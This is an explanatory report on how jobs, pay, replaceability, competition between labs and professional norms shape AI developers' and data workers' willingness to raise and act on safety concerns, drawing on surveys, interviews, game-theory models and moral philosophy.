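# How Jobs, Pay and Professional Norms Affect AI Developers' Support for Safety Practices

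## Who develops AI, and why might their jobs affect safety?

AI developers are people paid to design, train or test artificial intelligence systems, or to build products on them. Some earn millions of dollars a year for working out how to train a better model, while others earn about $15 an hour for scoring a chatbot's answers. Both groups carry out safety practices, which are steps a company takes to prevent harm from an AI system, such as testing it for risks, having a person check its output or delaying its release. Laws require some of these steps and executives order others, but developers do the work, and a developer who thinks a test is pointless or has no time for it can do it badly or skip it.

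Brundage, Avin and colleagues (2020) argued in *Toward Trustworthy AI Development* that "it is people who are ultimately responsible for AI development". Technology companies had by then adopted many non-binding statements of ethical principle. The paper's proposals were meant to change the incentives of the people involved, through measures such as outside audits and payments to anyone who finds a flaw. A developer's most ordinary incentive is the job itself. The employer who sets the developer's pay would also have to delay a product if the developer's worry turned out to be right.

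### Four groups of workers

Frontier labs, such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, are companies that train the most capable AI models. Their researchers are employees, and the best are very hard to replace. In *Researchers United?*, a Brookings essay from early 2025, a venture capitalist recalled a technologist's estimate that perhaps 100 people in the world knew how to make a state-of-the-art model, but acknowledged that the number had since grown. In *从实习生日薪5000，到上亿年薪，AI人才争夺陷入疯狂*, a recruiter told the Chinese financial site 华尔街见闻 that about 200 people in China can lead large-scale pre-training, the long first stage of building a model. Both figures are guesses, and recruiters profit from scarcity, but what employers pay suggests that they also think top researchers are scarce. Curi (2026), in *Inside the AI industry's grassroots rebellion*, reported pay packages in the hundreds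 of millions of dollars for the most elite.

Researchers also change employer often. 宁明亮Seerning (2026), in *AI 人才的天价年薪，定价权握在买方账本手里*, an article on the economics of AI pay, cites a count in which Meta hired 778 research scientists and lost 785 in a year, and the median researcher at Anthropic had been there for 0.8 years. The Anthropic figure partly reflects hiring, since the company's research staff grew by about 150 per cent and newcomers lower the median even if nobody leaves. The article argues that the pay premium belongs to the position more than to the person. Companies pay it to whoever is working on the current bottleneck, and it moves when the bottleneck does. If so, a researcher's bargaining power could fade quite quickly.

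Researchers at a lab can affect which features come first, how the company tests a new model and whom it hires. The Brookings essay describes this power enthusiastically but acknowledges that perhaps no single employee could stop a release, because executives control the budgets and one training run can cost hundreds of millions of dollars. The scarcity of AI talent also does not protect everyone at a lab from dismissal. Curi reports that OpenAI fired three employees in early October 2026 for allegedly mishandling sensitive information, while its researchers were openly challenging company policy.

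Safety and ethics staff work for the same labs and for larger technology companies, which usually call the field responsible AI, meaning work on fairness, privacy, transparency and related harms. They run risk tests, draft policies on how much risk is acceptable and advise on releases. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026) says that the results of risk evaluation "inform" release decisions, but somebody outside the safety team usually makes those decisions. An individual safety researcher at a frontier lab may be as sought-after as any other machine learning specialist, but a company can drop the safety or ethics function altogether because its models will still run. Google fired Margaret Mitchell, the founder of its AI ethics group, in 2021, and Microsoft laid off an ethics and society team in 2023. *Ghost Workers in the AI Machine*, a 2025 report by AWU-CWA, a union of Google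 workers, and the advocacy group TechEquity, includes both cases.

Software developers who build on AI models work for banks, hospitals, shops and software firms, and they usually rent the model from a lab. They cannot alter its training, but they can decide what data the product sends to the model, whether a person reviews the output before anyone acts on it, and what happens when the model is wrong. These choices may matter more to the product's users than anything in the lab's own policy. Employers can replace these developers far more easily than those at the labs. The Brookings essay estimates that thousands or even tens of thousands of people could fill most roles at an ordinary technology company. These developers also face a weak job market. IBTimes UK's *Laid Off in 2026* (2026) reported in August that technology companies had already cut more workers that year than in the whole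 of 2025.

Data workers label the material models learn from, write sample answers and rate what the models produce. They do most of the labour that AI requires, according to *Data Work in Egypt* (2026), but labs rarely employ them. Labs instead buy their work through vendors and online platforms. *The dual footprint of artificial intelligence* (2025) argues that this arrangement lets AI producers escape any responsibility for supervising these workers or setting their wages. *Where does AI come from?* (2025) points out that labs still impose their standards and priorities. In 2025, about 200 contractors who worked on Google's AI lost their jobs, as Tom's Hardware reported. Google responded, in a statement quoted in Gulf News' *Google mass layoff*, that the vendor GlobalLogic and its subcontractors were the employers and were responsible for working conditions.

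AWU-CWA and TechEquity surveyed 160 data workers in the United States between April and July 2025 and interviewed 15 of them. The respondents worked for 28 vendors, earned a median wage of $15 an hour, and had been with their current employer for a median of one year. Vendors had suspended 31 per cent of them at some point, mostly without pay. The survey recruited people through social media and worker networks, so it may over-represent dissatisfied workers, but better-paid data work looks no more secure. Mercor, a company that recruits professionals to train AI, has about 30,000 of them working in a given week. *他们的新工作，是教AI取代自己* (科技迷M, 2026) follows a copywriter who had lost her work to ChatGPT and joined a Mercor project. The project stopped two days after she started, and a supervisor cancelled it a few days later. Nobody had told her whose model she was training. Bianet's *Humans in the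 machine* (2026) finds that laid-off professionals, underemployed writers and people with new advanced degrees also do this work, which gives vendors many people to choose from. Data workers influence a model almost entirely through the care they put into each judgement.

### What safety practices cost, and who pays

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), an expert review of the evidence, describes most of the practices in common use. In red-teaming, a group of testers attacks a system to find out what it will do wrong. This takes staff time before a launch, when time is shortest. The testers are in an awkward position because any fault they find holds up their colleagues, but finding none does not show that the risks are low. Documentation takes less time, but the hours engineers spend recording a model's training, test results and limits in a "model card" or "system card" could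 have gone to work that managers notice more.

Content filters screen what goes into a model and what comes out. The company pays for the extra computing power they need, and users get a less useful product whenever a filter blocks something harmless. A staged release, in which the company gives the model to a limited group first, delays revenue and gives competitors time to catch up. Staff who own shares in the company bear part of that cost. Incident reporting, the recording and sharing of cases in which a system did harm, damages the reputation of both the company and the team that built the system.

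In an if-then commitment, a company promises that if a model reaches a certain level of dangerous capability, it will add protections or stop. OpenAI's framework, for example, has a "Critical" level at which the company is to halt further development until its safeguards meet a set standard. Making such a promise requires the company to give up almost nothing at first. The extra work or delay comes later and falls on whichever team is about to release a model.

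Data workers sometimes do safety work without pay. A former worker on the platform Outlier told AWU-CWA and TechEquity that adversarial probing, a form of red-teaming, had a limit of two hours per task, and that anyone who had not made the model misbehave by then received nothing. Workers were therefore not paid for finding that a model was robust. A rater at the vendor Telus described getting five minutes' pay to check each video for rule-breaking, though a video might last three hours and any extra time spent watching was unpaid.

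### Approval, voice and adoption

Developers can approve of a safety measure, speak up for it or carry it out, and any of these can occur without the others. Discussions of developers' attitudes often fail to separate them. An engineer may run a compulsory test every week and think it a waste of time. Another may think the same test vital but keep quiet when a colleague skips it. The Telus rater clearly believed that the job needed more than five minutes, but the pay rule discouraged doing it properly.

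Companies also show a gap between what they endorse and what they do. The *International AI Safety Report 2025* (2025), in an update that November, reported that at least 12 companies had published or announced frameworks for managing the risks of their most capable models. It also cited a study that found companies had kept earlier voluntary promises unevenly. They did best on measures such as watermarking AI-made content and worst on securing a model's weights, the learned numbers needed to copy it. A survey in which developers endorse safety testing is therefore good evidence that they approve of it, but rather weak evidence of what they do in the week before a launch. Employers can at least make it easier for staff to speak up. Anthropic's staff have three main channels for reporting safety concerns, one of them anonymous, according to *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* (2026).

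Four features of working life could affect where developers stand on any of these points. The first is job security, which is how likely workers are to keep their jobs or find equal ones after losing them. The less security workers have, the more reason they have to keep quiet about a skipped test. The second is automation interest, which is what workers stand to gain or lose when AI takes over work, including their own. People who expect a model to take their job may favour rules that keep a human in charge, while people whose bonus depends on the automation may resent those rules. Fear of being replaced is common among data workers, 36 per cent of whom told AWU-CWA and TechEquity that they believed they were training AI to replace their own jobs.

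Professional identity is a worker's view of what kind of worker they are and which duties belong to that role. An engineer who sees preventing harm as part of engineering will probably do some of it without being asked, while one who thinks it is the ethics team's job will leave it to them. A professional norm is a rule of conduct that members of an occupation expect one another to follow. People are embarrassed to skip a pre-release test when their colleagues expect one, and to insist on it when their colleagues expect speed.

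### Voice and exit

The usual terms for how people respond when an organisation they belong to gets worse come from the economist Albert Hirschman's *Exit, Voice, and Loyalty* (1970). Exit means leaving, and voice means staying to complain and press for change. The organisation learns more from voice, because people can leave without explaining why. Hirschman also thought that people tend to use voice less when exit is easy. In one of his examples, a state school declines and the parents who care most about quality move their children to private schools, so the school loses the people who could have pointed out what was wrong.

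Frontier labs may lose potential internal critics when senior staff leave. *Pathways to AGI* (2026) records that Anthropic's founders, including OpenAI's vice-presidents for research and for safety and policy, left OpenAI around the turn of 2021. Jan Leike, who co-led OpenAI's "superalignment" research team, left in May 2024, and Lilian Weng, a former head of safety systems, left that November. The founders' departure had some effect, since it produced a competitor with its own safety research programme, but each departure also removed someone well placed to object within OpenAI.

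Exit can also strengthen voice. A researcher whom rivals would readily hire can complain more effectively, because the employer knows the researcher could leave. But employees face a risk that dissatisfied customers, Hirschman's main case, mostly don't. A customer risks very little by complaining, while a manager may see an employee's complaint as disloyalty, so loyal staff may stay silent. Neither exit nor voice works well for data workers. A vendor can replace a rater immediately, and the lab may never learn why the rater left. One GlobalLogic contractor, in the Gulf News report, said that workers were afraid to talk for fear of losing their jobs. *Mapping Data Labour Supply Chain in Africa* (2025) describes data workers who publicly denounced their conditions after they had been dismissed and no longer risked losing that job.

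### Work without a licence

A doctor whose hospital orders something dangerous can reply that a medical board might withdraw their licence for obeying. Without it, the doctor could not practise anywhere in the board's territory. Most software developers cannot give this reply, because anyone may write software for a living. Professional societies publish codes of ethics, but they cannot stop members who break them from working as developers.

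Engineers in the United States have tried to extend professional licensing to software. Texas began to license software engineers in 1998, and in 2013 NCEES, the council that sets the country's engineering licence exams, introduced one in software. The engineers' society NSPE had argued that people who build critical systems, such as those behind emergency dispatch and power grids, should answer to state boards as other engineers do. Few people took the exam. NSPE's *NCEES Ends Software Engineering PE Exam* (2018) reports 81 candidates in five sittings. In April 2017 the exam drew 15 first-time candidates, compared with 317 for chemical engineering. Florida's licensing board, FBPE, explained that under the rule at the time, NCEES reviewed any exam with fewer than 50 first-time candidates across two consecutive sittings. NCEES discontinued the software exam after April 2019.

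The council's director of exam services explained the low numbers at the time by saying that it is hard to get people to take an exam when the boards do not regulate the profession. IEEE-USA, an engineers' association, has pointed software engineers to the computer engineering exam instead, and some may take it. But a voluntary licence is of little use in a dispute with an employer, who can give the work to someone without one.

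## Why might a developer who wants a safety measure not insist on it?

*The social dilemma in artificial intelligence development* (Strümke, Slavkovik and Madai, 2021) makes an argument about AI ethics that rests largely on an employer's power to give the work to someone else. In its example, developers building a tool to guide hiring find that it discriminates against minorities. Correcting the fault may make the product perform worse, and when the developers tell their managers, the managers may be indifferent or even threaten to replace them. Developers who approached the three researchers at conferences had described many such situations, and often asked whether they should risk their jobs over them. These anecdotes come from people who chose to come forward, so they show that the situation occurs but not how often.

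Strümke and colleagues define a social dilemma as a situation in which society would do best if everyone behaved in a certain way, but individuals refrain because behaving that way harms them too much. Society wants ethical AI, and the company wants to make a profit and survive. The developer, as a member of society, also wants ethical AI, but wants above all to stay employed. A developer who alone refuses to do unethical work bears the whole burden of refusing, and the public gains little or nothing because the company then hires someone willing. An ethicist whom the company places in the team has the same problem, being another employee.

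The threat of replacement works only while other qualified developers are willing to do the work. A developer who trusted the rest of the profession to refuse might therefore have no reason to give in. This makes the developers' position milder than the prisoner's dilemma in game theory, where each player does better by betraying the other whatever the other does. Strümke and colleagues hope that compulsory licences and professional registers will create roughly this kind of trust. But a company could still offer a large bonus to any developer who agreed to do the work, which would put developers back in a prisoner's dilemma.

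### A rule for speaking up

A simple comparison of expected gains and losses captures the choice. A developer who cares only about outcomes should speak up when

p × v > q × L

Here p is the chance that speaking up changes the outcome, and v is the change's monetary value to the developer. The chance that speaking up brings a career penalty, such as dismissal or a lost promotion, is q, and L is the size of that penalty. Both chances are measured relative to staying silent, so p is zero if the company would have run the test anyway.

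A developer may care a great deal about fixing a dangerous flaw and still keep quiet if an objection is unlikely to succeed and could lead to a penalty. Suppose, using invented figures, that the developer would give $200,000 to see the flaw fixed. If an objection has a 5 per cent chance of success and a 10 per cent chance of leading to a penalty worth $300,000, the expected benefit of objecting is $10,000 and the expected loss is $30,000.

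| Situation | p | q | p × v | q × L | Speak up? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alone | 0.05 | 0.10 | $10,000 | $30,000 | No |
| With many colleagues | 0.60 | 0.02 | $120,000 | $6,000 | Yes |
| Alone, with legal protection | 0.05 | 0.03 | $10,000 | $9,000 | Yes, narrowly |

The public would want the lone developer to speak up. If the flaw would do $5 million of damage to the product's users, a 5 per cent chance of preventing it is worth $250,000 to them, over eight times the $30,000 the developer stands to lose. But the developer cannot collect any of that $250,000 and would bear the whole loss.

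Joint action has such a large effect because it both raises the chance of success and lowers the chance of punishment. Managers find it harder to ignore or punish a hundred people than one. The table somewhat overstates the benefit of joining, though, because 60 per cent is the whole group's chance of success. A developer deciding whether to sign a letter should consider how much one more signature raises that chance. To justify an expected penalty of $6,000, it would have to add at least three percentage points. The hundredth signature may do so if a hundred is the number that makes executives listen, but the hundred-and-fiftieth probably will not. Joint action can therefore fail because everyone waits for others to sign, even when all of them want the measure.

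Legal protection lowers q, or lowers L by compensating the worker afterwards, but it doesn't make the employer listen. With L at $300,000, the law would have to bring q below one in thirty for this developer to speak alone. In a 2024 letter that The Hill reported, 13 current and former employees of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic wrote that confidentiality agreements stopped them from voicing concerns "except to the very companies that may be failing to address these issues". Such agreements lower p for objectors who can address only the employer, and may raise L for those who break them.

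The rule also leaves out the value some people place on having objected, even when the objection fails. The lone developer would have to value that at more than $20,000 to speak up, and plenty of people might. Others would be ashamed to have signed off on a product that later hurt someone. The rule therefore doesn't fully describe anyone's motives, but it helps show which change in circumstances would alter a decision.

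### "Someone else will do it anyway"

People who stay silent often explain that refusing would achieve nothing, which in terms of the rule means that p is close to zero. The philosopher William MacAskill gives the most careful version of this argument in *Replaceability, Career Choice, and Making a Difference* (2014), although his subject is career choice. He imagines a charity worker who saves ten lives a week. If the next applicant would have saved nine, the worker saves only one extra life a week. Similarly, an engineer who joins a petrochemical company adds only the pollution beyond what the next applicant would have caused, and may even cause less. MacAskill concludes that taking such a job and giving much of the salary to good causes can be better than taking a harmless job that pays less.

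Experimental evidence suggests that people are more willing to cause obvious harm when they think their refusal alone wouldn't prevent it. Falk, Neuber and Szech (2020), in *Diffusion of Being Pivotal and Immoral Outcomes*, offered people money for agreeing to the killing of mice. Some people decided alone about one mouse. Others decided simultaneously in groups of eight, and all eight mice died if even one member agreed. Significantly more people took the money in the groups, where refusing saved the mice only if the other seven also refused. A developer whose work any of several colleagues could do is in much the same position. The experiment involved no managers or careers, so it separates the effect of believing that refusal is useless from the fear of punishment.

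Developers may be harder to replace than MacAskill's argument implies. His subtraction depends on the job being competitive and the replacement doing nearly the same thing. 80,000 Hours, a careers advice organisation that he co-founded, promoted the argument in its early days but later apologised for oversimplifying it. In *‘Replaceability’ isn’t as important as you might think (or we’ve suggested)* (2015), it pointed out that skilled posts often stay empty when a candidate declines, and that the second choice may be much worse than the first. Even if a replacement would have done half the harm, the person who took the job is still responsible for the other half, which is large if the total harm is large.

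These corrections matter most at frontier labs. If a lab needs four months to replace a specialist, it may prefer granting a two-week test to losing the person who asks for it. A developer at an ordinary software firm has less bargaining power, but a replacement would still need time to learn the code, which a team close to a launch may not have. "Someone else will do it" is therefore a prediction about a particular job, and the person making it usually has a motive to believe it.

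Even if the prediction is right, it does not settle what the developer is responsible for. According to 80,000 Hours, most moral theories other than consequentialism hold that it is wrong to shoot someone even if a hitman is about to shoot them anyway. In a 1975 paper, summarised in Pomona College's course notes *Making No Difference* (2019), the philosopher Jonathan Glover described a hundred bandits who each take one bean from each of a hundred villagers' plates. No villager would notice the loss of one bean, but all of them lose their lunch. Glover argued that each bandit has done a share of the harm equal to one whole lunch. A student on the course objected that in many real cases, such as air pollution, each person's share is tiny. That objection is weaker for a developer on a team of six, whose share is larger than one driver's share of the air pollution in Los Angeles.

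Bernard Williams's example of George is close to this developer's situation. George opposes chemical weapons and is offered a job making them. If he declines, a far more zealous person will take it. Williams thought George's convictions still gave him a strong reason to refuse. MacAskill accepts this but replies that many people who enter a controversial industry have no such convictions. A developer who is told to ship without a safety measure they want does have such convictions, so this reply does not apply to them.

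The argument that someone else would do the job anyway may justify staying in it, but it does not justify behaving exactly as the replacement would. MacAskill gives the example of a petrochemical engineer, who has a further reason to take a job if she can cause less pollution than the next applicant. His historical example is Oskar Schindler, who ran munitions factories for the Nazis and deliberately made them less efficient than another manager would have. Similarly, a developer who stays because a successor would care less about safety has a reason to speak up about it, since the successor would not.

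### The same problem between companies

Managers make the same excuse for their companies. David Krueger, an AI researcher, told a Canadian parliamentary committee that companies race partly because they think "If we don't do it, somebody else will". He thinks they are wrong to believe that nobody can stop the race (transcript at openparliament.ca). Strümke and colleagues also see a second dilemma at the company level, because a company that takes on the cost of ethical development alone may lose ground to its competitors.

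*The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development* (Askell, Brundage and Hadfield, 2019), written while all three were at OpenAI, describes how competition can discourage spending on safety. If one company cuts its safety spending to move faster, its rivals can expect to fall behind, which gives them a reason to cut theirs too. If they all do so, each ends up in about the same place as before but with a more dangerous product. In an example with invented payoffs, two companies each decide whether to carry out a full safety test, and each payoff is the company's own profit.

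| | Rival tests | Rival skips the test |
|---|---|---|
| **Company tests** | 10 | 2 |
| **Company skips the test** | 12 | 5 |

Whatever its rival does, the company earns more by skipping the safety measure. The rival faces the same payoffs, so both skip it and earn 5 when they could have earned 10. Askell and colleagues list five things that make cooperation more likely: confidence that the other side will cooperate, a larger gain when both cooperate, a smaller loss for a company that cooperates alone, a smaller gain for a company that cheats alone, and a worse result when both cheat. Drug companies also want to be first to market, but regulation, liability and customers' demands have made unsafe products expensive for them. These pressures are weaker for AI companies, partly because buyers cannot easily judge how safe a model is and partly because much of the harm falls on people who never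 bought it.

*Mediating artificial intelligence developments through negative and positive incentives* (Han, Pereira and colleagues, 2020) models when the danger of a disaster is enough to make companies careful. It uses evolutionary game theory, which assumes that players copy whichever strategies are doing best. Two teams race over many rounds for a large prize. A safe team pays for precautions and moves at speed 1. An unsafe team skips them and moves faster, say at 1.5, but if it wins or ties, it may suffer a disaster and lose everything.

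Suppose unsafe teams run a 60 per cent risk of disaster, and a safe team racing another safe team has a payoff of 1. The prize is so large that the smaller sums barely matter. An unsafe team racing a safe one takes the whole prize instead of half and moves 1.5 times as fast, so its expected payoff is 0.4 × 2 × 1.5, or 1.2. Two unsafe teams get 0.4 × 1.5, or 0.6 each, and a safe team racing an unsafe one gets almost nothing. Each team is therefore tempted to drop its precautions, although both would be better off if both kept them. At this speed, the trap exists for any risk between about 33 and 78 per cent. Above that range, the danger is enough to keep teams safe. Below it, two unsafe teams do better than two safe ones, and Han and colleagues warn that strong penalties there would hold back useful innovation. Their calculation counts only the teams' own winnings, and adding the harm to outsiders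 would make precautions worthwhile at lower risks.

In the model, a team that starts safe and then copies its rival's last move does nothing to prevent the slide. People still seem to watch their rivals closely. In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, Fernández Domingos and Han (2026) had 338 people play a similar race in pairs, with a maximum risk of 10, 60 or 90 per cent. They had predicted that players would choose the unsafe option less often at 90 per cent than at 60, but found no difference. Players' general attitude to risk did not predict their choices either. The strongest predictor was whether the opponent had just played unsafe. Being ahead also seemed to make players more careful, but the evidence for this, on which the paper's title rests, is weaker, because the result was statistically significant in only one of the two fullest analyses.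 All the findings about rivals came from exploratory work after the planned tests had failed.

In Han and colleagues' model, a disaster ruins only the team that took the risk. Fudenberg and Koh (2026), in *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, assume instead that a disaster ends both companies' profits, which makes restraint more likely. The companies race when the risk of disaster is low. When it is high, racing cannot last, because the leader gains by pausing until safety research catches up. At intermediate levels of risk, either racing or restraint can persist. Restraint is harder when companies keep their strongest models secret, because each can build up a lead before the other notices.

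None of these models shows that real companies are in such a trap. Askell and colleagues acknowledge that the first company to enter a market often does worse than later ones, which can learn from its mistakes and use its research. *Social physics in the age of artificial intelligence*, a 2026 review, criticises the existing models for concentrating on races with a single winner and for neglecting the social setting of AI development. That setting includes a company's staff, but these models treat each company as a single player and so leave out employees who might object.

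### How a rival's launch becomes a deadline

Most developers don't see the market calculation behind a launch date, only the date itself. Suppose a company expects a rival to launch in ten weeks and estimates that each week it launches after the rival will cost $2 million in lost customers. A two-week safety test that takes $100,000 of staff time would cost $4.1 million if it made the company launch two weeks after the rival. The executives may want the test and still choose a date that leaves no time for it. The product manager passes on the date, and the team spends its time on features already promised to customers. Everyone would notice a missing feature on launch day, but a skipped test becomes apparent only if something goes wrong, perhaps after the team has moved to another project.

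The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes the same trade-off for companies that delay a release to test more. For the developer, a deadline worsens both probabilities in the speaking-up rule. It lowers p, because the manager would have to give up millions to say yes, and it raises q, because the objector is holding up colleagues who have worked late for weeks. If p falls to 0.02 and q rises to 0.15, the developer compares an expected benefit of $4,000 with an expected loss of $45,000, even though the flaw and the developer's concern for users have not changed. Someone who asks for the test while managers are still drawing up the schedule will meet much less resistance, but developers often find faults late.

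A developer also has no good way to check whether the rival is as close as managers believe. Han and colleagues point out that people may cut corners just because they believe they are in a race, whether or not they are.

### Wanting a rule for everyone

In the example of the two companies, a regulator could fine any company that skips the test. With a fine of 4, a company earns 10 by testing and 8 by skipping if its rival tests, and 2 by testing and 1 by skipping if its rival skips. Both companies therefore test, neither pays the fine, and each earns twice what it earned before. A fine of 2.5 is less reliable because a company then expects to earn more by testing only if it thinks its rival is more likely than not to test as well, so the result depends on whether the companies trust each other to test.

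A developer can skip a safety test today and support a law against skipping it without being inconsistent. Askell and colleagues quote the sociologist Douglas Heckathorn's distinction between what people are inclined to do themselves and how they want others to behave, and in a collective action problem these conflict. The law also helps the developer, who can ask for the test by pointing to the rule, without needing courage or the manager's goodwill. A replacement who complied with the law would have to run the same test.

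Staff and executives at frontier labs have asked for government action. In July 2026, more than 1,200 employees signed a statement, "Pacing the Frontier", urging the US government to back an international framework that could slow AI development. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) reported that signatories acknowledged that "intense competitive pressure" prevents any one lab from slowing alone. In June, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had called for binding regulation modelled on the US aviation regulator that would require technical testing of the most advanced models.

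A lab gives up less by making such requests than by slowing down alone, so the requests are weaker evidence of its commitment to safety. Fudenberg and Koh note critics' warning that government intervention could mainly protect established companies and their profits. A rule also has to cover every important competitor. Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race* (2026) reported that the Trump administration told the labs the United States cannot pause because China would not.

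## Does the risk of losing a job keep developers from raising concerns?

Developers often say that the risk of losing a job keeps them from raising concerns. *It's about power* (Widder, Zhen and colleagues, 2023) gives the fullest account of their reasons. It reports a survey of software engineers about whether they had ever had ethical concerns about a system, what they did about them, and what made acting easier or harder. The survey ran from May to August 2022 and drew 115 responses, and 21 of the respondents also gave interviews. They had a median of 15 years' coding experience, and about 60 per cent lived in North America. Only one interviewee worked for one of the largest technology companies at the time. Most of the others were contractors, worked for firms that sell to other businesses, or wrote software for companies outside the technology industry.

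Respondents decided for themselves what counted as an ethical concern. Seventeen wrote about military uses of their work, such as navigation software for autonomous drones. Fourteen wrote about privacy, 13 about advertising, and 11 about the surveillance of workers or citizens. Three worried that their software would put people out of work. The survey also covered work outside AI, although most interviewees were building "smart" systems.

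How companies responded to a concern depended heavily on how much of the business it called into question. When one engineer noticed a problem in a simulation of lifting cranes, at a time when crane accidents were in the news, the company investigated and found a data-entry error. He also objected to a feature for an insurance client. The feature rounded a property's coordinates, which could wrongly deny people some types of insurance. He proposed adding a third answer, "maybe", that would prompt a further check, but the client said she didn't care. His manager threatened to fire him if he refused to build the feature, and he resigned.

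Another interviewee worked for a payday lender and objected to payday lending itself. He saw no point in raising this objection with the founders, because "you're actually asking to shut down the business". In the speaking-up rule, his p, the chance that objecting changes anything, was close to zero, so the size of any penalty hardly mattered and fear had little to do with his silence. A researcher who only counts how many people stay silent could easily and wrongly conclude that he was intimidated.

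### Money, visas and seniority

Many engineers told Widder and colleagues that they could not afford to act. They mentioned families, high prices and, in one case, just "Money". Those who had acted often had some financial security, such as savings or having no debts or dependants. One interviewee no longer needed the salary after their father died and left them life insurance money. The parents of the engineer who resigned over the insurance feature had promised to keep him from becoming homeless.

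Immigration status can make losing a job much more serious. An H-1B visa lets a foreign professional work in the United States for an employer that sponsors them. One interviewee said that Indian engineers on these visas have very little time to find another job before they must leave the country, so they take whatever is available.

Seniority helped people who wanted to move to a different project. One respondent who did so credited both seniority and a wide choice of other work. Small firms with one product cannot offer that choice. Another respondent's company had a policy that let anyone, even a junior engineer, decline to work on software for military use.

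These explanations are believable, but they are weak evidence of why people stayed silent. Engineers gave them afterward, and "I couldn't afford to" is a more comfortable explanation than "I didn't care enough". Widder and colleagues recruited through social media, message boards and ethics channels, which attracted people who already had concerns to report. They warn that their results cannot show how common any concern is.

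The study also has no comparison group. To find out whether insecurity silences people, a researcher would have to check whether engineers with secure jobs object more often than engineers with similar concerns and insecure jobs. The stories about savings and helpful parents are the closest evidence, but they come mostly from people who did act, and nobody knows how many engineers with equally good savings kept quiet. Some respondents also described influences unrelated to money. A few found it harder to object because their boss was friendly, and one found it easier when working remotely because he cared less about his manager's opinion.

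Most research on this subject is limited by its reliance on interviews with small samples. *What We Know about Responsible AI Practices in Industry* (Deng, Balayn and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 161 studies published up to August 2025. Of these, 106 used interviews as their main method, with an average of 27 participants, and only two ran controlled experiments.

### Promotions and personal risk

Many developers worry less about being fired than about being passed over for promotion. *Co-Designing Checklists to Understand Organizational Challenges and Opportunities around Fairness in AI* (Madaio, Stark and colleagues, 2020) draws on interviews and workshops with 48 practitioners from 12 technology companies, including product managers, data scientists and designers. Participants wanted to press harder for fairness but worried that this would hurt their careers. One described being "this annoying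 squeaky wheel". Another had heard senior employees on a panel tell a room of junior designers to do the ethical thing and not worry about their careers, and said, "that's an easy thing to say for a senior level person".

The participants hoped a checklist would help, because colleagues would find it hard to call someone a troublemaker for asking a question that everyone had to ask. In the rule's terms, a checklist lowers q by making the objection routine. Madaio and colleagues did not count how many participants worried about their careers or follow anyone to see whether objecting led to a lost promotion. That link would also be hard to prove, since a manager can always give another reason for denying a promotion.

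Ali, Christin and colleagues (2023) found in *Walking the Walk of AI Ethics* that ethics staff often felt at risk, even though companies pay them to raise problems. The study drew on 25 interviews, 21 of them with people who worked or had worked in or close to AI ethics, and on about 40 hours at public talks, conferences and webinars in 2022. The ethics workers said that colleagues mostly agreed with them, but that executives had given them no authority to change a product before launch. They had to persuade product managers one team at a time, and those managers had to meet launch dates and targets such as revenue and monthly users.

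Frequent reorganisations then broke up the relationships this persuasion depended on. One intern had three bosses in three months. Because no formal process required anyone to look for harms, those who did were choosing to hold up their colleagues and were personally blamed for it. An interviewee called Sam said that "being very loud about putting more brakes on it was a risky thing". Another, Dave, had started his company's AI ethics work. He left because he expected that he would one day find a serious fault close to a launch and have to become a whistleblower without protection.

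The best evidence of fear in the study may be how people responded to the study itself, because this is behaviour rather than an explanation given afterwards. The researchers contacted more than 150 professionals, and many declined, some because of non-disclosure agreements or advice from company lawyers. Four of the 25 who took part refused to be recorded, partly because they saw it as a risk to their position. However, this is evidence about talking to outsiders, and someone who avoids researchers may still be willing to argue with a manager. The refusals also make the sample hard to interpret, because the most frightened people probably stayed away, while people with a grievance were probably keener than average to talk.

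The three safety researchers whom OpenAI fired in October 2026 said their dismissal would make others afraid to raise concerns, according to CBS News' *OpenAI defends firing AI safety researchers over alleged "breach of trust"*.

### Moral fatigue

Some people stop raising concerns even though no one has threatened them. The doctoral dissertation *Beyond the Algorithm* (Malone-Gawu, 2025; published online 2026) describes "emotional and moral fatigue" among practitioners who keep arguing for fairness and keep losing. An AI architect said, "You get tired of bringing up fairness when every meeting ends with KPIs". KPIs, or key performance indicators, are the numbers a company uses to judge its teams. Another participant described becoming "the conscience in the room".

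Unlike fear of dismissal, fatigue can build up even if the employer never punishes anyone. Objectors learn from each failed attempt that p is low, and each new attempt takes effort and causes embarrassment. A company could therefore guarantee every objector's job and still end up with silent staff by ignoring them. Widder and colleagues also heard of anxiety and depression after failed objections. The engineer who resigned over the insurance feature said he had since tried not to get too involved in new jobs, so that leaving would be easier.

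The dissertation is weak evidence of how widespread this is. It rests on nine interviews by its main count, although its table lists ten participants. Three of the ten were founders, who presumably had no boss who could fire them. Malone-Gawu reports that women and members of racial minorities felt the strain more, but so few interviews cannot establish a difference between groups. The broader finding has more support, because Deng and colleagues found several studies in which people doing responsible AI work described burnout, often because they had taken on work beyond their formal role.

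### People who object without much security

Some people with little protection object anyway. One of Widder and colleagues' interviewees, who was on a contract in the aid sector, had helped build an application that matched people with jobs. He thought nobody was vetting the employers properly and urged senior managers to spend more on vetting or slow the project down. A director told him that his contract prevented the organisation from firing him, but that the aid sector was small and his career in it was "pretty much over".

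In the study by Ali and colleagues, a Black doctoral student called Ayesha, who had worked at several technology companies, felt she had to speak up whenever she thought something terrible was happening. She observed that the people most committed to the work had often experienced discrimination themselves. For them, the value of the change (v) may be high enough to outweigh a large risk.

Speaking up can be sensible even for someone who has an insecure job and cares only about outcomes, because q includes only the extra risk that objecting brings. Members of an ethics team that the company has already decided to close gain nothing by keeping quiet. A contractor whose project ends next month risks only a month's pay by objecting, provided that other employers don't hear about it. People have the most reason to stay silent when they would keep their job by saying nothing and could not easily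 replace it. An engineer on an H-1B visa is often in this position.

Larger surveys suggest speaking up is fairly common. In *Who Speaks for Ethics?*, Olson, Fischer and colleagues (2025) surveyed 217 software practitioners through a paid online panel in August 2024 and January 2025. About 57 per cent said their employer's software raised ethical issues to some extent. Of those, only 19 per cent said they rarely or never shared their views on these issues with more senior colleagues, and 25 per cent said they could rarely or never intervene. Women were more likely than men to say they had shared their views, and Black respondents were more likely than White respondents to say their views had influenced the product.

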